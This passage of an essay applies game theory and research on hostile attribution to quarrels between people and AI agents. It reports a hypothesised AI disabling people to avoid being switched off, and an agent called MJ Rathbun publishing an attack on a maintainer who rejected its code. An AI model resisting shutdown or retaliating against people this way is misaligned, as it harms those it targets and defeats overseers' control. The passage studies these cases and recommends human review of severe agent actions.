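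Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. If people leave the AI alone, it does best by disabling them before they change their minds. If they attack, it does best by fighting back. People have the same incentives toward the AI. Both sides would be better off at peace, but each has reason to attack whatever it expects the other to do. Each has this reason even without fear, unlike Schelling's householder, who would gladly have let the burglar leave if he had not been afraid.

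They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They think a bare right not to be harmed would do little, because it wouldn't give either side much to gain from continued peace. Trade would give both sides more to gain, because people and AI systems could make many small deals, each worth more than a war. Trade is supposed to discourage war between countries in much the same way.

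As an invented example, suppose the payoffs without trade are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where peace is worth 3 to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth 5. If trade raises the value of peace to 6, the payoffs become these, with people's listed first.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People hold back** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

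This is a stag hunt. Holding back is now the better choice as long as the chance of being attacked is below 50%, whereas without trade, attacking was better at any level of trust. So in this example economic rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and they make expectations matter more. If people believed that AI systems would probably attack anyway, they would still have reason to strike first.

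One objection is that the argument treats an AI's goals as fixed. Developers can try to train systems that don't mind being switched off, and such systems would have no reason to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein can reply that their article is about what happens when this training fails. But then the case for rights depends on how often it fails, and giving property to systems that would have been harmless without it has its own drawbacks.

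The two sides would also need to be fairly evenly matched, because trade keeps the peace only while each side gains more from it than it could take by force. Today people can easily switch off an AI system, and it can do little to stop them, so it would have nothing to gain from an attack. A system far more powerful than people might be able to overpower them just as easily. It could gain from hiring people but gain more from taking the land and energy they use.

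Trade might even shift that balance. An AI system that can own property can buy computers and grow stronger. If a successful attack would be worth 5 to it this year but 7 in ten years, a peace worth 6 will not last, and people who see this coming have a reason to attack now. This seems to me the most serious problem with the proposal, because the rights that give the AI a reason to keep the peace could later make it strong enough to break it. Courts could limit what AI systems may own, but tighter limits reduce what the systems gain from trading.

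Finally, neither people nor AI systems act as a single player. One company could attack an AI system that every other company wanted to trade with, and one copy of a model could break an agreement that thousands of others kept. The two-player game leaves out the problem of identifying who made the attack or broke the agreement.

An article predicting war between people and AI can also end up in the text that developers use to train later models. The expectation can then lead to hostility even if nobody treats the AI badly, because the model learns from the predictions how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on different amounts of writing about AI, then giving them scenarios in which an AI could act well or badly. Extra documents about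 AI misbehaving made the models choose bad actions more often, while extra documents about AI behaving well cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training to be a helpful assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small by current standards, and choosing an answer in a written scenario is easier than carrying out an attack, but the experiment still shows that predictions about AI can influence how it behaves.

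### How an AI agent differs from a human opponent

In a quarrel between a person and an agent, the agent's training usually keeps it from retaliating. Suppose a user answers each slight with 1.5 times the severity he receives, and the agent answers with a fifth of what it receives. Each full exchange is then 0.3 times as severe as the last, so the quarrel dies out quickly even though the user escalates each time. This protection depends on the agent's instructions as well as its training. MJ Rathbun had instructions in its file to push back, while Shambaugh notes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their websites.

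The human usually has more power too. A user can insult a chatbot and close the window, and the chatbot can't follow him. He therefore risks little by being rude, and he lacks one of the main reasons for striking first, since there is no attack to pre-empt. Power was divided differently in the matplotlib case. Shambaugh could reject the agent's code, but he couldn't switch the agent off or find out who ran it, while the agent could research him and publish around the clock. A human contributor with a grudge would have needed rest and had his own reputation to protect. Shambaugh argues that reputation can't restrain an untraceable agent that its owner can edit or copy at will.

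Copies also change what people can learn from one bad encounter. A man attacked by a stranger learns little about the next stranger, but if a copy of a model attacks him, he has some reason to expect the same from another copy in the same situation, because both had the same training. The next copy may have very different instructions, though. With many copies, attacks can also be frequent even if the rate is very low. If a model attacks after one refusal in 10,000, and 100,000 copies each get one refusal a day, there will be about ten attacks a day. People would regularly read about them and might come to expect an attack from any agent, even though 9,999 refusals in 10,000 would not lead to one.

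An agent may also forget a quarrel that the person remembers. According to its file, MJ Rathbun started each session fresh, and its files were its memory. Unless someone saves the quarrel to a file, the agent will hold no grudge when it next meets the person, and may be puzzled by a cold reception. Saving the quarrel can carry the grudge into later sessions.

Even if the agent's files were deleted, other agents could still read what it has published. Shambaugh worries that an employer might ask a chatbot to review his job application, and that the chatbot would find the article and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. Within days of the attack, the news site Ars Technica published a story about it containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had invented. The site then retracted the story.

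## When to act on an early sign of hostility, and how a hostile exchange is ended

After MJ Rathbun's article, a maintainer who gets a curt comment from another AI agent might want to block it at once. Real attackers exist, and waiting for proof can let them strike first. But treating every curt stranger as an attacker can make harmless people angry, and their anger then looks like proof of hostility. Which risk is greater depends on how common hostile parties are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and whether the first move can be undone.

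### What a hostile reply tells you

Suppose that 10% of the people a man deals with are hostile and the rest are benign. If he opens politely, 80% of the hostile people and 10% of the benign ones reply with hostility. If he opens aggressively, 90% of the hostile people and 70% of the benign ones do. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 people.

| His opening | Hostile replies from the 100 hostile people | Hostile replies from the 900 benign people | Chance that someone who replied with hostility is hostile |
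|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 80 | 90 | 80 in 170, or 47% |
| Aggressive | 90 | 630 | 90 in 720, or 12.5% |

A hostile reply to a civil opening is a serious warning, because it raises the chance that the other person is hostile from 10% to 47%. The same reply to an aggressive opening raises it only to 12.5%, because most benign people would also have answered that way. Someone who opens aggressively and then forgets it will estimate the chance at 47%, almost four times the correct figure.

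The mistake gets worse if he repeats it. Suppose he is aggressive three times and gets a hostile reply each time. Suppose also that each reply depends only on what the other person is like and how he has just treated them. He will be 98% sure that he has found an enemy, when he should be 19% sure.

The table also shows how suspicion can produce hostility. An aggressive opening gets 550 more hostile replies than a civil one, and 540 of them come from benign people. But people who favor early suspicion can point out that the other 100 people were already hostile, and that an aggressive opening may have scared some of them off. The table counts only replies, so it leaves out any attacks that the aggression prevented.

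The share of people who are hostile matters just as much. If only 1% are hostile, a hostile reply to a civil opening raises the chance that the other person is hostile to about 7%, so they are probably just having a bad day. If 40% are hostile, the same reply raises it to 84%. A prison guard and a librarian could therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same insult.

### Why people leave out their own part

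People often judge someone's character from behavior that the situation fully explains. Gilbert and Malone (1995) review decades of research on this tendency in *The Correspondence Bias*. They compare it to seeing a balloon rise on a windy day and concluding that it contains helium. In one experiment they describe, by Jones and Harris, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even students who were told that a debate coach had assigned the writer's side thought he believed some of what he had written.

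In a quarrel, each person's behavior is largely a response to the other's. The man who threw rocks at his neighbor's dog provoked the neighbor's anger, but he still attributed it to the neighbor's character. Two of the causes that Gilbert and Malone list for this error would apply to him. He might not notice that his own act put pressure on the neighbor, or he might notice and correct for it too little. The students who knew that a debate coach had assigned the writer's side did correct somewhat, because their conclusions about the writer were much weaker than those of students who thought he had chosen it. So a man who remembers his own aggression may still arrive at an estimate somewhere between 12.5% and 47%.

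Some evidence suggests that a clearer account of the situation helps. A later paper, *Correspondence Bias*, studies investment decisions in which people have to separate a fund's performance from the whole market's. It reports that making information about the situation easier to process reduced the error among the people most prone to it. This may not carry over to fights, because people in a fight, unlike investors judging a fund, may not want to see their own part in it.

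### The cost of each mistake

Even when the estimated probability of hostility is correct, the best response also depends on the losses each response could cause. Suppose ignoring a real attacker causes a loss of 10, and retaliating against a benign person also causes a loss of 10, because it starts a needless feud. A protective step, such as locking a door for a week, causes a loss of 1 whoever the other person is and stops any attack. The table gives the average loss from each response.

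| Chance that the other person is hostile | Do nothing | Retaliate | Lock the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 1.25 | 8.75 | 1 |
| 47% | 4.7 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Locking the door has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance is between 10% and 90%. So if a minor protective step like this is available, a man who wrongly believes 47% instead of 12.5% still does the right thing. But if he had no lock, and ignoring an attacker meant a loss of 50 instead of 10, the expected loss at the correct figure of 12.5% would be 6.25 for doing nothing and 8.75 for retaliating. Believing 47%, he would expect to lose 23.5 by doing nothing and 5.3 by retaliating, so he would start a feud he should have avoided.

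The lock does little harm partly because it is reversible. If a benign neighbor took it as a lasting insult and the harm rose to 5, the lock would never be clearly the best choice in this example. Doing nothing can also have irreversible results. In Abbink and de Haan's game, a player whom the other disabled could never strike back, so a player who waited to be sure could lose everything. People who disagree about whether to act on early suspicion may therefore agree about the probabilities but disagree about which mistake they could recover from.

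### Forgiving and making amends

Two players who copy each other need a way to stop retaliating once they have started. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that some unconditional generosity, such as forgiving an occasional betrayal, can repair the damage that rare errors do to tit for tat.

Suppose each player forgives one betrayal in three. In each round of an echo, one player has just been betrayed, so the echo has a one in three chance of ending. It lasts three rounds on average, and fewer than 2% of echoes survive ten chances to end. If only one of the players ever forgives, the echo still ends, but it has a chance to do so only every other round, so it lasts five or six rounds on average.

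Forgiving a third of betrayals is also about the most that is safe with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose someone betrays a generous player once and then goes back to cooperating. He gains 2 points by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the generous player retaliates two times in three, and he then gets 0 instead of 3, so he loses 2 points on average and the betrayal gains him nothing overall. If she forgave half of all betrayals, he would lose only 1.5 points on average and would benefit from cheating her from time to time. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives Molander's general formula, which sets the limit at one third for these payoffs.

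Forgiving a player who always defects still raises his score and lowers the forgiving player's. Against strict tit for tat, a steady defector gets 1 point a round once retaliation begins. Against a player who forgives a third of the time, he gets about 2.33, while the forgiving player's score falls from 1 to 0.67. Molander is right that this doesn't make exploitation worthwhile for a player who wants points, since he would get 3 by cooperating. But a defector who is too stubborn to cooperate, or who enjoys hurting people, does better against a forgiving opponent than a strict one.

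Generosity may therefore work best after stricter players have dealt with the defectors. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe an earlier computer simulation of 100 strategies in which the more successful ones spread. At first, the strategy closest to constant defection seemed to be taking over. Then a nearly strict version of tit for tat displaced it, and much later a strategy that forgave about a third of betrayals won. In their own analysis of three strategies, Núñez Rodríguez and Neves prove that the generous one can take over from some starting mixtures, provided it doesn't forgive too much.

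The player at fault can also end an echo by making amends. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. If A defects by accident in round 3, B retaliates in round 4 while A keeps cooperating, and both are cooperating again by round 5. If B defects without provocation, A retaliates as usual, so B can't exploit A's contrition. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity and contrition in tournaments and simulations. Generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors. Contrition was even better against players who had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

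But contrition works only if A knows that it betrayed B. If A cooperated and B mistook it for a betrayal, A sees no reason to accept the retaliation. A party that forgets its own opening move will likewise take every hostile reply as unprovoked. Generosity doesn't require the two sides to agree on who started the quarrel, so it is more useful in most real quarrels.

### How people handle errors

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied whether people forgive in this way. In the experiment, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a seven in eight chance of being followed by another. In most games, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew this and could see what their partner had done, but not what the partner had meant to do. The table shows the games with the highest reward for cooperation, in which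 a player gave up 2 points to give the other 8.

| Chance that the computer reversed a move | None | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Cooperated overall | 78% | 82% | 59% |

People were much slower to retaliate when a defection could have been an accident. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. GPT-4 also became more forgiving when its prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. People's leniency doesn't seem to have come from kindness, because those who kept cooperating after a defection gave no more than others when they later had money to share with a stranger.

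Patience also helped. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using and what each would earn against that mixture. In the games with the highest reward and an error rate of one in eight, a player who retaliated only after two defections in a row would earn 29.7 points per game, only slightly more than the 29.0 for strict tit for tat. Refusing to forgive made a larger difference. A player who defected forever after a single defection would earn 24.0, and one who always defected would earn 21.0. Lenient players did better even though almost a quarter of the people they met always defected.

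The result reversed when cooperation was worth less. In games where a player gave up 2 points to give the other only 3, always defecting would earn 3.7 points, while waiting for two defections before retaliating would earn 1.5. A lenient player loses points whenever the other defects on purpose, so leniency is worthwhile only if it preserves enough cooperation to make up for those losses.

Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that a player who thinks everyone defects may never learn otherwise, because he almost never tries cooperating. They don't claim to have measured players' beliefs, but in the games with the highest reward, 16% of players defected in more than 85% of all rounds. Meeting a partner who began by cooperating did not make these players more likely to cooperate with their next partner.

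A player could also have exploited this patience. In the games with the highest reward, the best plan was to defect first and then retaliate only after two defections in a row, but it would have earned just 0.2% more than the best cooperative strategy. In games with half that reward, the best exploitative plan would have earned about 5% more. Hardly anyone seems to have used these plans, though they might become common if people had more time to find them.

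FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. It succeeded in that it found a statistically significant result in the same direction. But the players knew exactly how often accidents happened. Two neighbors who have fallen out have to guess, and each may think that only his own side has accidents.

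### Announced concessions

Forgiving one betrayal may do little for two sides that have been hostile for years, since each will see a single friendly act as an accident or a trick. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), a book about the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a remedy he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of small concessions, invites the other to respond in kind, and makes the concessions on schedule even if the other side does nothing at first. The concessions should be easy to verify, and the first side should keep enough strength to defend itself. If the other side takes advantage, the first side retaliates only as much as it has to and then returns to the plan.

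Announcing a concession in advance shows the other side that it is deliberate. If a country withdraws some tanks without explanation, its rival may think they needed repairs, but if the country said in March that it would withdraw them in May, the rival can't plausibly call it an accident. A concession is also a civil opening, so the reply to it is much better evidence about the other side than the reply to a threat, as in the example with 1,000 people.

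The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested parts of Osgood's plan in laboratory games from the 1970s on. Announcing cooperative intentions made the other player more cooperative, and repeated conciliatory acts increased trust. Keeping the two players' power equal helped protect the conciliatory one from exploitation. These results support the separate parts of the plan, but they are weaker evidence about whether a government would stick to it while domestic opponents called it weak.

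The usual historical example comes from June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not resume atmospheric nuclear tests unless other countries did. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers, and the two countries signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests that August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this "the Kennedy experiment". But it had no control group, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, so they may have been ready for an agreement anyway.

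In the deterrence model, a greedy rival takes each concession as a sign of weakness. Osgood's plan limits the resulting damage by keeping concessions small, but doesn't remove it. If several concessions go unanswered, that is a reason to stop.

### Training people to consider an accident

Unlike concessions, which change what the other side sees, training can change how a person interprets what they see. In 1993, the psychologists Cynthia Hudley and Sandra Graham reported a trial with African American schoolboys, many of whom were aggressive. They randomly assigned the boys to lessons on judging other people's intentions, lessons on an unrelated skill, or no lessons. The first group learned to look for signs of what another child meant, and to consider that the act might have been an accident when the signs were unclear. Afterwards, the aggressive boys in that group saw less hostile intent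 in ambiguous provocations and were less inclined to respond aggressively. Their teachers also rated them as less aggressive.

Ian Penton-Voak and colleagues tried a simpler method in 2013. They showed people faces with expressions between happy and angry, and used feedback to teach them to see more of those faces as happy. Afterward, healthy adults reported less anger, and young people at high risk of offending were less aggressive according to both their own reports and independent ratings.

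Unlike most research on hostile attribution, these trials changed the suspicion itself, and aggression fell. That is good evidence that suspicion causes some aggression, although the training may also have made people calmer in other ways.

Learning to look for signs of intent can help a boy judge it more accurately, while training him to see ambiguous faces as happy makes him less suspicious of everyone, including people who really are angry. That helps someone who sees threats everywhere, but it could be dangerous for a boy whose classmates often do mean to hurt him.

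### Practices for AI agents

These findings suggest several practices for language-model agents, but the findings come from research on people and simple games, so developers should test the practices before relying on them.

An agent should record what happened separately from what it thinks the other side intended. For example, it could enter "the supplier has not answered since Tuesday" in a field for facts and "the supplier is stalling" in a field for guesses. A program that shortens the record can then drop the guess and keep the fact.

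An agent's record of an exchange should show its own last act next to the other side's reply. The Gemini model in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament counted its opponent's two defections without mentioning that Gemini had defected first. A line reading "it defected after I defected" would have shown the model why its opponent defected, and might also have made contrition possible. The investment research suggests that people reason better when such information is easy to use. It is an open question whether models do too, since a model can have a fact in its input and still give it too little weight.

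Asking the other side for an explanation before retaliating usually has little downside, and the answer can be informative even if hostile parties lie. Suppose 80% of benign parties give a convincing explanation, and 40% of hostile ones do too. An agent that initially sees a 47% chance that the other side is hostile should lower that estimate to about 31% if the explanation is convincing and raise it to about 73% if it isn't. The question should be neutral, because asking "Why are you cheating us?" is itself aggressive.

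If the agent has to act before it knows the answer, it should choose steps that protect its own side without harming the other. It could withhold a payment until the goods arrive, limit what the other agent can access, or ask for a deposit. It should also say what the step is for and when it will end. An explanation may not be enough for every agent, because even a harmless refusal can look like an attack, as it did to MJ Rathbun when Shambaugh closed its request.

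A person should decide whether an agent takes a severe or irreversible step, such as making a public accusation or canceling a contract. This would have helped in the matplotlib case only if the operator had looked at the article before it was published, and he says he didn't. The reviewer also needs the full record of what both sides did. If the agent sends only "this supplier is hostile, approve retaliation?", the reviewer will probably approve it. A reviewer who is sent every curt message will soon approve everything without reading it, so the agent should decide which cases to refer by how much harm a mistake could do.

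### When the benefit of the doubt is unsafe

Patience makes much less sense with someone who has attacked before. Suppose a known attacker has a 90% chance of still being hostile, and he replies politely to a polite message. With the rates from the first example, his reply lowers that chance only to 67%, because one in five hostile people also reply politely. If a woman's former husband has beaten her and now writes her a kind letter, she has good reason not to meet him alone, and asking her to consider a benign explanation would be bad advice.

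Giving the benefit of the doubt is also unsafe if a single attack could be final. A bank can't wait for a second theft before it changes the lock on the vault. The players who waited for two defections could do so safely because they lost only a few points to the first.

The first offense is a particular problem for AI agents that deal with the public, because an attacker can come back under a new name. If an agent forgives everyone's first attempt at fraud, a man with 100 accounts is forgiven 100 times. Forgiving a third of attempts at random is no better, since he can keep trying until one succeeds. The agent should block the harmful act every time, whoever attempts it. It can do this without deciding that the customer is an enemy, and can still answer his next ordinary question politely.
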